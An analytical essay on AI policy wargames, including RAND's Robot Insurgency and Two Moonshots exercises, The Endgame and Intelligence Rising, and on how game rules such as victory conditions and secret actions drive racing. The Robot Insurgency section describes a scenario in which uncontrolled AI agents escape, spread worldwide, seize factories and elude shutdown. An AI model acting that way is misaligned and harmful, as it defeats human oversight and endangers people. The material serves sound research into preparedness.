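In the Optimal China game, China's players had an American president to bargain with. In most of RAND's Day After exercises, the participants all advise the same government and have no rival team to race or negotiate with. By contrast, D. Scott Phoenix's game The Endgame has about 40 players in competing teams and almost no limit on what a team can do.

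### A crisis in two hours

RAND doubts that the US government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because the effects could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. It expects policy to develop through crises, and it designed the exercises to rehearse those crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour exercises set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. Participants don't need to prepare, which makes a scenario easy to repeat.

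In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, participants represented the interests of their assigned posts on the National Security Council but didn't have to imitate anyone who had held them. In each of the two turns, an expert briefs the group on the latest intelligence and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of possible responses drawn up by fictional staff, and the group recommends what the President should do.

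The crisis usually worsens in the second turn, which opens with much the same news whatever the group recommended in the first. Participants then judge whether their earlier advice still makes sense. In some runs they also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis.

### Who is behind the attack?

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible until the second turn, set a week later, when participants learn that it was uncontrolled AI agents. By then, the agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. They don't communicate, so their motives are unknown.

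Participants' advice in the first turn depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, the US might need a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, the US would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. Participants thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

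Suppose the committee puts the chance that China is responsible at 40%, a rogue AI at 35% and terrorists at 25%. China is the most likely culprit, but there is a 60% chance that the right response involves working with China. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse, and one good piece of evidence could reverse it. This helps explain why participants in every run wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

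Participants discussed who was responsible because RAND had invited them to. Their response to uncertainty is more informative. When they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

### Facing a rogue AI

Once participants knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do so, because it would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the communications networks the group would need to coordinate a response.

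Participants concluded that the US would have to do much of the work before such a crisis. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, a way to analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. All four groups said that cooperation with China would be vital and that a back channel set up in advance would help.

Smith and colleagues report that some participants in every run wanted a plan to keep AI research going during a cyberattack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. Their list of the capabilities and plans that participants wanted doesn't include a pause in AI development. In the Optimal China game, alarming evidence from an American lab seemed like the best hope for a pause. Players in Robot Insurgency saw far more alarming evidence, but some of them took it as a reason to build more AI.

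This differs somewhat from continuing to race after a warning. Stopping work on new models would do little about agents that had already escaped, and participants were willing to switch off a lot of existing technology. They also had no finished system of their own to hold back.

Of the 50 participants in the four groups, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former government officials. The findings therefore largely reflect what policy analysts think a government should do.

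Smith and colleagues had not yet analysed trends across a large number of runs, which they would need to do before judging which policies work best. They planned to rerun the scenario with some of the missing capabilities in place. For example, they might let participants trace the attack quickly, to see whether this changed their decisions as much as expected.

RAND has since combined results from many more games. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, none of them Robot Insurgency, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17. Both compile the issues players considered important and the capabilities and plans they wanted.

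### Racing, slowing down or negotiating with China

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario that produced the clearest disagreement about racing. In the first turn, US intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

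Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. The outcomes of the two AI Futures sessions depended on a similar difference between presidents.

Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. They gave more serious thought to options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. To help American companies, participants often suggested more investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

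Participants had trouble settling the disagreement because they couldn't check the technical claims on either side. China's 12-month deadline might be unrealistic, and a company asking for government support has a reason to exaggerate. Predd and colleagues found that participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself.

Many players in RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario favoured sabotaging a Chinese AI system, and *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that some suggested stealing it. Later in the scenario, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications. The evidence pointed towards Beijing, but a Chinese AI might have been acting outside its operators' control. In Robot Insurgency, players learned for certain that a rogue AI was responsible, and they wanted China's help. The difference fits what players said about attribution, but Cyber Surprise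 also begins with China gaining an advantage over the US, which could make players more hostile from the start.

Slowing down was unattractive to players even when they worried about AI's effects at home. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another set of 26 games, though the two sets share a scenario and may overlap. Players feared that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest over lost jobs, but that the US could lose economic and geopolitical ground if it slowed down, and they found no easy solution.

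A simulated pandemic didn't produce a consensus for restricting AI either. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus accidentally escapes and spreads worldwide. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which wouldn't require anyone to slow AI development.

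A government may also hesitate to restrict a company it has supported. In the European exercises, criminals used a government-backed AI model, the fictional FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Shamir and colleagues found that acting against its developer would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. Then a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, so restricting FlowGPT would have done much less to stop the attacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis and spent time debating whether they were in one.

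Public pressure for a slowdown could also be hard to interpret. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence. In such a crisis, officials might mistake a genuine campaign to slow AI down for part of the attack.

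Nobody plays China in these exercises, but RAND studies relations between states in other games, such as Breakwater. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another game, about how the development and use of AGI might change those relations.

### War and an attempted coup in The Endgame

Most of what outsiders know about play in The Endgame comes from the game designer who attended the preview. Phoenix gave the teams no resources to track. OpenAI's players could release a new model just by declaring it, and China's players could launch a cyberattack the same way. The only real limits were what their characters would plausibly want and what Phoenix would allow. Intelligence Rising, by comparison, gives each team two policy actions per turn.

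The designer thought players would have trouble guessing what was allowed. For example, a team might not know whether it could build a chip factory in the Texas desert, or whether it could also do something else in the same round.

The US and China went to war early in the game. The designer thought such games probably always involve some conflict between states, but also suspected that having only two governments presupposed that they would fight. An earlier version had included the European Union, whose players apparently found little to do. The designer would prefer several major powers that could change sides.

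The three people playing "The Public" spent two rounds complaining and worrying, then tried to launch some kind of coup against the US government. The game never settled whether they succeeded. This is weak evidence of how a real population would react to AI, because three people with almost nothing to do for about an hour may start a coup just to take part. The designer blamed the structure of the game, which treated the public as a team much like OpenAI. A better version might have many spectators who could vote, start companies or join protest movements, so that governments and companies would have a reason to keep them happy.

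Some players were also unsure whether the three-person AI team represented a superintelligence with its own goals or people misusing powerful AI models whose safeguards they had removed. The answer affects who should cooperate with whom, because a superintelligence might threaten the US and China equally, while each government could suspect the other of backing a group of hackers. The uncertainty seems to have been accidental in The Endgame, whereas RAND deliberately created a similar one in Robot Insurgency and resolved it in the second turn.

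For a new version, the designer suggested that the AI's players start mostly as spectators and gain secret abilities as companies release better models. Each new model would earn its company money but might turn out to be dangerous, so companies would have to weigh the risk every time they moved ahead. A reader of the proposal suggested letting an online audience play the AI together. A crowd might plan better than one person, which could partly solve the problem Adler noticed when his own plans fell short of what a superintelligence could devise.

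Running the game must have been difficult. Forty players in teams of three would make about 13 teams, and three rounds in an hour and a half leave 30 minutes for each round. If the facilitator spends ten of those minutes deciding results and each team takes only one action, each action gets about 46 seconds. The facilitator would have to decide the outcome of a war between the US and China in that time, or make the other teams wait.

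### Offering China a pause in each format

Suppose the American players in both formats want to offer China a six-month pause in AI development. In a Day After exercise, they have to persuade the rest of the committee. Someone representing the military might object that China will cheat, and someone representing the Treasury might worry about a stock market crash. The notetaker records their reasons, which could help a real government prepare for the same argument. But China never replies, so the group can recommend a pause without finding out what China would want in return.

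In The Endgame, the Chinese players can answer a proposed pause within minutes. They might refuse, ask for advanced chips, or accept and secretly keep working. The Americans have to deal with a real person's response, and OpenAI's players may object that nobody consulted them. However, the game doesn't track researchers or compute, so a secret project wouldn't use up either. The facilitator would have to decide on the spot whether anyone notices the cheating, so a broken pause might reflect that ruling more than how hard pauses are to keep.

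Participants in the Day After exercises also have no budget to limit their choices. They can ask for backup power systems, a team to analyse AI models and a back channel to Beijing, all in the same meeting. With a fixed budget, they would have to decide which of these to give up.

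## Which rules produce which behaviour

A game's rules can make people look more or less cautious than they are. It is hard to tell how much any single rule matters, because no published exercise has changed one rule while keeping the others the same.

For most of the habits they observed, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the rules they consider relevant. For companies' neglect of safety, for example, they list the victory conditions, the research rules and the safety check. They know the game well, but all three rules applied throughout the games they reviewed, so they couldn't see how companies behave without those rules. They list no rule for China's steadiness, although only the US team has to roll for elections.

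### What the designers intended

Some behaviour is designed into the game. In Intelligence Rising, the designers intended companies to outpace a passive government, though the passivity itself comes from the players.

The designers have explained several other rules. They limited teams to two policy actions to create an "attention economy". Avin and colleagues made research depend on scarce AI talent to create competition, which they hoped would push players towards more creative ideas. They sped up AI progress partly to make the game more dramatic. The faster pace also let players work with familiar politics instead of imagining the governments of 2060.

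CSER says the victory conditions were one of several changes meant to keep the game focused on its main purposes and make it easier to evaluate. CSER doesn't mention wanting players to race, but a rule's effects can differ from what its designers intended.

The table compares the purposes of eight rules with their likely effects. The effects are inferences from comparing games and from the incentives each rule creates.

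| Rule | Purpose | Likely effect on players | Evidence for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory conditions | Focus the game and help evaluate it | They deploy before a rival can | Weak, since players raced without them |
| Known last turn | Fit the game into an afternoon | They deploy at once and break promises | Weak to moderate |
| Secret actions | Explore when teams hide research | They cheat, spy and assume the worst | Moderate for cheating, weak for racing |
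| Few actions per turn | Make attention scarce | They neglect slow or distant problems | Moderate |
| Safety costs research capacity | Explore competition for scarce talent | They leave safety until late | Moderate |
| Late start | Begin while the scenario is still fairly predictable | They bargain in a hurry | Weak |
| Role briefs | Help people play unfamiliar roles | They become more cautious or more competitive, depending on the role | Strong in other fields, weak for AI |
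| Facilitator's discretion | Allow players to try anything | They repeat whatever the facilitator lets succeed | Strong for outcomes, weak for habits |

### Racing before there was a way to win

The early history of Intelligence Rising offers a partial test of whether victory conditions cause racing. By 2020 its designers had run more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. In the free-form games of the first two years, players could choose their own roles and try anything they had time for. These games had no technology tree and no official way to win.

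The free-form games varied so much that Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns. They list topics that came up in at least one game, including secret research, espionage, poaching of researchers, international agreements and joint safety work between companies. Players therefore thought of both competitive and cooperative moves without a scoring rule to prompt them, but the list doesn't show which kind was more common.

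One free-form game had three players, as the presidents of the US, China and the EU, and no company team. By the end, in 2035, somebody had developed AGI, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. The facilitator decided how fast technology advanced, so this apparently reckless race to AGI may not have been the players' choice.

The way these games ended may also have hidden some restraint. According to CSER, a free-form game typically continued until RTAI emerged, so if players had agreed to stop for six years, the facilitator could have kept the story going until someone built it anyway.

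Players raced in almost all games of the next version. The designers had not yet added victory conditions or simplified the technology tree, so neither change can be the original cause of the racing.

The technology tree could be one reason players pursue advanced AI, because it gives them something to aim for. A team that has to assign researchers every turn will also probably make progress even if it feels no urgency. The free-form games had no technology tree, but they differ too much from one another to show what effect the tree has.

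Victory conditions might also have strengthened an existing habit. The designers introduced them in the same period as the simpler tree, the list of concerns and the move online, so even if players had started racing harder, no one could have told which change was responsible.

Some games may be more fun with a way to win. The designer who attended the preview of The Endgame thought leaving out win conditions would be more scientific but less satisfying. One alternative was to give each faction its own public goal and make everyone else lose if the AI achieved its goal.

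### Deploying now or waiting

Victory conditions affect the choice to deploy by setting how much losing is worth. In an invented example, a team has a finished system with a 60% chance of being safe. If the team spends another turn on safety research, that chance rises to 90%, but a rival has a 50% chance of deploying first. The rival's system has a 60% chance of being safe. Winning safely is worth 1 to the team, losing to a safe rival is worth 0.2, and a disaster is worth 0.

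Deploying now is worth 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.51, which is 0.45 for the chance of winning safely (0.5 × 0.9 × 1) plus 0.06 for the chance of losing safely (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2). The team therefore deploys, even though it knows waiting would make its system much safer.

More effective safety research wouldn't persuade the team to wait. Even if waiting made its system certain to be safe, waiting would be worth only 0.56. The team fears losing its turn to a rival whose system may be unsafe, and better research on its own system doesn't reduce that risk.

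Slowing the rival does help. If the rival's chance of deploying first falls from 50% to 20%, waiting is worth about 0.74, so the team should wait. This change could represent a pause that both sides can verify, a longer lead, or better security that stops the rival from stealing the system. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better whenever the rival's chance is below about 38%.

The team should also wait if losing is less bad. If the rival still has a 50% chance of deploying first but losing safely is worth 0.8, waiting is worth 0.69. The higher value for losing safely could represent a believable promise to respect the loser's independence, an agreement to share the benefits of AI, or a player who cares more about humanity's survival than about who wins. Losing safely has to be worth at least 0.5 for waiting to break even.

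Under the written rules of Intelligence Rising, when one team deploys safely, the others still lose. A player who cared only about winning would value losing safely at 0, which lowers the value of waiting to 0.45. The designers could change one sentence in the players' slides, and nothing about the technology, so that everybody wins when anyone deploys safely. Losing safely would then be worth 1, waiting would be worth 0.75, and the same team would hold its system back instead of deploying it.

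The example assumes that a team deploying now would deploy alone. If the rival has a 50% chance of deploying on the same turn, and both systems must be safe, deploying now is worth only 0.48, even if the team counts a shared success as a full win. Waiting is then slightly better, at 0.51. Players can easily overlook this when each team makes its own safety roll, and those who do will deploy too readily.

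### Safety that costs research capacity

In Intelligence Rising, researchers who work on safety can't work on the next level of the technology tree. A company with six dice that needs one success to advance will get it 91% of the time if it uses all six, but only 70% of the time if it puts three into safety. Its chance of advancing two levels in a row falls from 83% to 50%. Players can easily see this slowdown right away, but they don't see the benefit of safety work until a roll at the end of the game.

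A controlled experiment with a similar trade-off suggests that players will often give up safety for speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and had them play companies developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

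A player who won or tied the race risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings from it. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race was otherwise the same for every group.

Participants chose Unsafe frequently in every group, even when the maximum risk was 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

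The size of the prize may explain some of this. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player who chooses Unsafe once beats an opponent who always plays Safe. That choice raises the player's share from half the prize to all of it and carries a setback risk of only 10%, even in the most dangerous group. If both players choose Unsafe once, they tie again and each has taken on risk without gaining anything. Because even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, the only careful player stands to lose the half they would have received in a tie.

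The experiment doesn't show how players behave when the safe option is just as fast, because Safe was always slower. It also leaves out the danger to others, since one player's setback didn't hurt the other. In Intelligence Rising, a single unsafe system ruins the game for everybody, so the tabletop players had more reason to be careful. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they still left safety until late and never delayed deployment over it.

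### A known last turn

On the last turn, a team that waits may never get to use its safer system. Suppose the team in the earlier example reaches that turn and values an unfinished game at 0.2, the same as losing safely. Waiting is then worth only 0.16. Even if the team valued an unfinished game as highly as winning, waiting would be worth 0.56 and the team would still deploy. A refusal to delay on the last turn is therefore weak evidence of how the same players would behave with three turns left.

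Promises are also weaker when players know when the game will end. If nobody can punish a team that cheats on the last turn, everyone has reason to expect cheating then. That gives them less reason to keep their word on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn.

Facilitators' observations fit this explanation. Several teams often deployed on the final turn, and hurried agreements tended to end in defection. But late in the game, teams also have the most advanced AI, the largest cyber forces and the longest-held grudges. These pressures could produce the same behaviour even if nobody knew when the game would end.

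People can race even when they don't know which turn will be the last. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, every race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. People still often chose Unsafe. The experiment didn't include a version with a fixed ending, so how much knowing the last turn affects racing remains unknown.

Facilitators of tabletop games could copy this rule by rolling a die after each turn, starting with the fourth, and ending the game on a one or a two. Games would last six turns on average, or about three hours. About 13% would need a ninth turn, which could be a problem if the room is booked only for an afternoon.

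### Secret actions

Secrecy makes it harder for a team to know when waiting is safe. Suppose the rival's chance of deploying first is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. A team that can't tell which is true has to treat the chance as 50%, so in the earlier example it deploys. A team that can see the rival's progress waits when the chance is 10% and deploys when it is 90%. Openness would halve the number of hasty deployments in this example, but in the other half of cases it would confirm the team's fear that the rival is likely to deploy first.

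Secret actions make it easier to cheat on a treaty, and facilitators saw players use them for this. Their effect on racing is less certain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that companies almost always raced when all research was public. The free-form games also allowed secret actions, so they can't be used to compare play with and without secrecy.

The experiment suggests one reason why openness doesn't stop a race. Participants could see their opponent's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. Among those who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 65%. Seeing a rival cut corners may encourage a team to do the same, unless it can respond in another way, such as by imposing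 a penalty.

Falling behind was also associated with more Unsafe choices, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the statistical significance of this result depended on whether the analysis included first-round choices. The pattern was different for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against treating the patterns as proof of cause and effect.

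### Few actions and a late start

A limit on actions encourages teams to work on problems they can solve quickly. In a five-turn game of Intelligence Rising, a government has ten policy actions. If it uses one each turn on national advantage and two in total on elections, it has three left for everything else. A serious inspection regime could use all three and wouldn't bring any benefit until late in the game, whereas a new cyber programme takes one action and may be useful the next turn.

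The other exercises are consistent with this. Participants in RAND's Day After exercises, who have no limit on the number of actions, ask for many kinds of long-term preparation. But they also have no rival team and aren't trying to win, which may instead be why they are more far-sighted. Real governments can do more than two things at a time, although their leaders' attention is limited too.

Starting late leaves players less time to build trust. In the AI Futures game with a cautious China, the players had nine months, so they were unlikely to set up careful inspections.

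Extra time doesn't seem to be enough to make players slow down, however. Intelligence Rising gives players ten years or more, and they agreed to slow down in only a few of the 43 games. In the AI Futures format, a worried American president got a pause. Players' goals may matter more than the starting date. The free-form games used starting dates from 2020 to 2028, and comparing them might have helped to test this if they hadn't differed in so many other ways.

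### Role briefs and the cast

Experiments in other fields provide good evidence that roles change people's judgement. Avin and colleagues cite Cyert, March and Starbuck, who found that people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role. They also cite Babcock and colleagues, who found that people interpreted the same briefing material differently according to their role. Someone playing Alphabet's chief executive may therefore sincerely consider Alphabet's system safer than a government player would.

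Role instructions can push players in either direction. In the free-form games, players had to pursue their character's goals realistically without being too conservative. The designers suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. In a game with 40 actions, that means about four unlikely ones, which might include a surprise attack or a dramatic treaty. In the AI Futures game with the worried president, the organisers went further and wrote the desire for a pause into the role.

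The choice of roles also matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the early games tried out teams that could neither build advanced AI nor govern it directly. These teams had few useful actions and rarely affected the outcome much, which is partly why the later game concentrates on four powerful teams. This makes the game easier to run, but it also removes players whose main interest might be slowing the others down, such as a protest movement or a group of smaller countries. The less powerful teams in the early games were weak partly because the facilitators decided what they could achieve.

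### The facilitator's rulings

A facilitator can change a team's decision by announcing news. In the deploy-or-wait example, a team should wait if its rival has a 20% chance of finishing first. If the facilitator then announces that an outside laboratory has published a breakthrough, and this raises the rival's chance to 50%, the team should deploy. A cautious team then looks reckless, even though neither team did anything to change the odds.

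Players also learn what works from the moderator's rulings. In the Paris session that TIME reported, the moderator responded to the American chip ban by raising the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Another moderator might have decided that China would respond with its own export ban, and the players might have spent the next hour on trade talks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to.

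In the free-form games, the facilitator's beliefs determined almost everything. Avin and colleagues tried to compensate with a discussion at the end, in which players could object to how the facilitator had resolved their actions. The discussion can reveal a bad ruling, but too late to change how anyone played.

The existing records might show how much the facilitator matters. Three people facilitated the 43 games, taking part in 20, 19 and 15 of them, and at least 32 games had only one facilitator. If teams hacked each other twice as often under one facilitator as under another, that would suggest the facilitator influenced play, though not conclusively, because the facilitators worked with different groups and regularly exchanged ideas.

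### How to test one rule at a time

The victory conditions would be a good rule to test first because they are easy to change. Half the groups could play under the present rule, in which a team wins by safely deploying its own system. The other half could play a version in which every team wins if all deployed systems are safe. The technology tree, dice, number of turns and role sheets would stay the same.

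The organisers would need to assign groups at random. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on governance and markets. If most of the policy groups got the new rule, the rule might seem to make players more cautious even if it had no effect. Each facilitator should also run both versions equally often and follow a written guide for common rulings, such as whether a theft succeeds.

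Before the first game, the organisers should publish exactly what they will count. For example, they could count a delay whenever a team has a finished system, hears its odds of passing the safety check, and chooses not to deploy that turn. The facilitator would record every offer and the response to it. Each team could also write down privately how likely it thought a rival was to deploy first and how bad it would be to lose. If the new rule worked by making defeat less painful, teams should rate losing as less bad, but their estimates of a rival deploying first should stay about the same.

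The main difficulty is running enough games. Suppose that teams delay in 5% of games under the old rule and 30% under the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the organisers would need about 35 games of each version. That is 70 four-hour sessions, and Intelligence Rising's facilitators took almost four years to run 43.

A shorter game would make this practical. Every group could start from the same saved position, with one team's system finished and a rival close behind, and play only the last few turns. Seventy one-hour sessions are manageable. In a full-length game, players reach those turns after three hours of lying to each other, which may affect how they play, so the organisers should repeat any striking result in some full-length games.

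The same short game could then test other rules, one at a time. In one version players would know which turn is last, and in another a die roll would decide when the game ends. The designers could also make all research public, add a third action per turn, or give teams safety researchers who can't do anything else. If players still refused to delay in all these versions, the rules would be a less convincing explanation for racing.

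*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives reasons for caution about using language models in place of human players, though models could play thousands of games in the time it takes to organise one human session. It had models play an AI race similar to the one in the human experiment, and found that presenting the same game in a different but equivalent way could change how they played later on. Models that could recall the rules didn't always keep track of the state of the game. The models also differed from one another in how they responded to risk, opponents and their position in the race.

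When models play the game, the organisers could mistake the effect of a change in wording for the effect of a rule. They could check for this by writing each version of the rules in several equivalent ways and seeing whether the results agree. Models might still be useful for finding loopholes before the human sessions, such as a victory condition that lets a team win by doing nothing.

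## How far the reports can be trusted as a guide to real decisions

In 2025 Axios wrote that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition in AI. The game can do that only if its players decide roughly as real leaders would and its facilitators report those decisions accurately. There are reasons to doubt both. But some real decisions made since the summer of 2026 can now be compared with the games.

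### The people behind the review

Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox helped design the game, ran the 43 sessions, supplied all the observations and co-wrote the review. They point out that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that the team recruits new facilitators through its own professional networks. If all three believed that states will try to steal an AI lab's secrets, that belief could influence the rules, their rulings on whether a theft works, and which games they remember best, and nobody with a different view would be there to object.

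A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who hadn't facilitated any of the games, made the process more careful. He gave each facilitator a summary of the forms for only that person's games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitators could also reread a report they had written for the client. Then, before hearing the others' lists, each facilitator listed the patterns he had seen.

The three facilitators first listed players' habits separately, which was sensible because a habit that three people list separately is better supported than one they agree on in conversation. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues publish only the result of the next step, in which the facilitators sorted and labelled the notes together and added further observations. Readers can't tell whether all three had listed the "bad losers" who attack the leader, or whether one had and the others agreed. The three had also been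 exchanging lessons for years, so even their separate lists weren't fully independent.

No facilitator ran more than 20 of the 43 games, so a claim about "most games" combines the partial views of three facilitators. The forms could have corrected faulty memories, but they cover only 17 games, and facilitators may have been keener to write up the exciting ones. In an invented example, the runner-up attacks the leader in 12 of the 43 games, or 28%. If facilitators filled in forms for 9 of those 12 games and 8 of the other 31, attacks would appear in 53% of the forms. Someone who used the forms to refresh his memory would think attacks were nearly twice as common as they were.

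The review also contains a small counting error. It lists 38 sessions for existing groups but divides them into 22 paid and 17 unpaid, which adds up to 39. The records were informal, and no finding depends on this error.

Money seems unlikely to have distorted the findings much. Facilitators received a fixed fee for paid sessions and often waived it, so a dramatic result didn't earn them more. The game's purpose is a bigger concern. Its designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and a review that found companies behaving responsibly would have made the game less useful for that. Findings that go against the facilitators' own preferences, such as their growing acceptance of a Chinese win, are therefore more credible.

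### Who played

Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and many players therefore came from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. Of the 38 sessions for existing groups, half were for university courses, other training courses or student groups, and four were for AI companies. The review does not list governments as a client type, although some of the three groups listed as "other" may have been government bodies.

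Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that at least 39 of the 43 games included players with expert knowledge, and that this made the actions and stories more realistic. But they count people in training as experts. Of the 25 games in which most players worked in AI or were training to, only 10 are known to have had a majority already working in it. In the other 14 of the 39 games, the only experts may have been two students.

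Even expert players may have no experience of making the decisions the game asks of them. A researcher who has studied AI governance for ten years knows the arguments for delaying a dangerous system, but has probably never had to cancel a launch that colleagues spent a year preparing.

This selection of players could bias the results in either direction. People who worry about AI risk should be more willing to delay, which makes it more striking that no team did. But they have also read a lot about AI races and may expect their rivals to rush. In the earlier example of a team choosing whether to deploy or wait, waiting was better only if the rival's chance of deploying first was below about 38%. A player who has read many race scenarios might put that chance at 60%, while an executive who has seen many launches slip might put it at 25%. The player would then deploy and the executive would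 wait, even if they cared equally about safety.

The players also changed over the four years. Later groups knew more about AI risk, and the facilitators found that this focused the games on race dynamics and the difficulty of coordinating. Some of those players may have raced because they thought the exercise was about racing.

The review describes plans for a separate study of the players, based on surveys and interviews. An earlier version of the review, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), lists it as forthcoming work by Mani and colleagues, but it doesn't seem to have been published as of December 2026. The study wouldn't be fully independent, because Lara Mani helped develop the online game. Its main focus is also how the game affects players, so it may not show whether they decide as real leaders would. Still, interviews could reveal why teams refused to delay, for example whether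 they thought Tencent was about to win or just wanted to see what happened before the session ended.

### Whether a team's outlook affects its choices

A military wargame provides some evidence that who is on a team matters. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, each advising the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

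Teams that were aggressive in the first move were aggressive in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that first tried to calm the crisis. The first choice did not affect the briefing for the second move, so the gap probably comes from the teams themselves. Some may have been more hawkish from the start, or may have wanted to stay consistent with their first recommendation.

The gap is less certain in the published version of the study, which covers 107 of these experts in 21 teams. Lamparth and colleagues report about 91% and 67% in that version, with overlapping margins of error. Both figures are high partly because they label 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including one for preserving the status quo.

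The researchers collected information about the players' careers, age and education, but their main results don't compare groups such as military officers and academics. They did vary the backgrounds of simulated players when language models played the game. This made no significant difference, even when they described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. Real pacifists and sociopaths would presumably disagree about whether to fire on a ship, so these results are better evidence about the models than about people. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. But organisers can't assume that a model told to play a Chinese official will play Intelligence Rising as a group of Chinese officials would.

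If a team's outlook carries over from one move to the next, five turns by the same team provide much less evidence than five separate teams would. Similar groups could also repeat, session after session, a habit that other people wouldn't share. The simplest check would be to run the same game with people who rarely play it, such as company directors or serving ministers.

### Role-play as a way to forecast

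The best evidence for role-play as a forecasting method is the research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, in which acting out a conflict produced much better forecasts than thinking about it. This research supports Intelligence Rising better than the facilitators' own defence, which relies on their players' expertise. But role-play helped in that research because someone in the other role could respond. A student playing Alphabet against a determined Tencent player might therefore be a better guide to real decisions than a professor working alone and writing about Alphabet.

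Those researchers could compare the role-plays with conflicts that had already ended, which isn't yet possible for RTAI. Intelligence Rising also covers a decade or more, and each decision affects the next. Even if role-play got any single decision right 70% of the time, which would be impressive, it would get all five decisions in a five-step story right only 17% of the time. A finding about one kind of decision, such as how companies respond when a rival gets close, is therefore more trustworthy than the plot of any one game.

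The designers mostly make more modest claims. Avin and colleagues called role-play "a promising methodology" for exploring AI futures and for training, and CSER says the game lets decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. A game can do this without predicting anything. A minister who has never considered that a rival might steal a finished AI system can benefit from a game in which this happens, even if real theft turns out to be rare. The later review cites work led by Gruetzemacher which found that games were among the most feasible techniques for anticipating AI futures, though a feasible technique may still be inaccurate.

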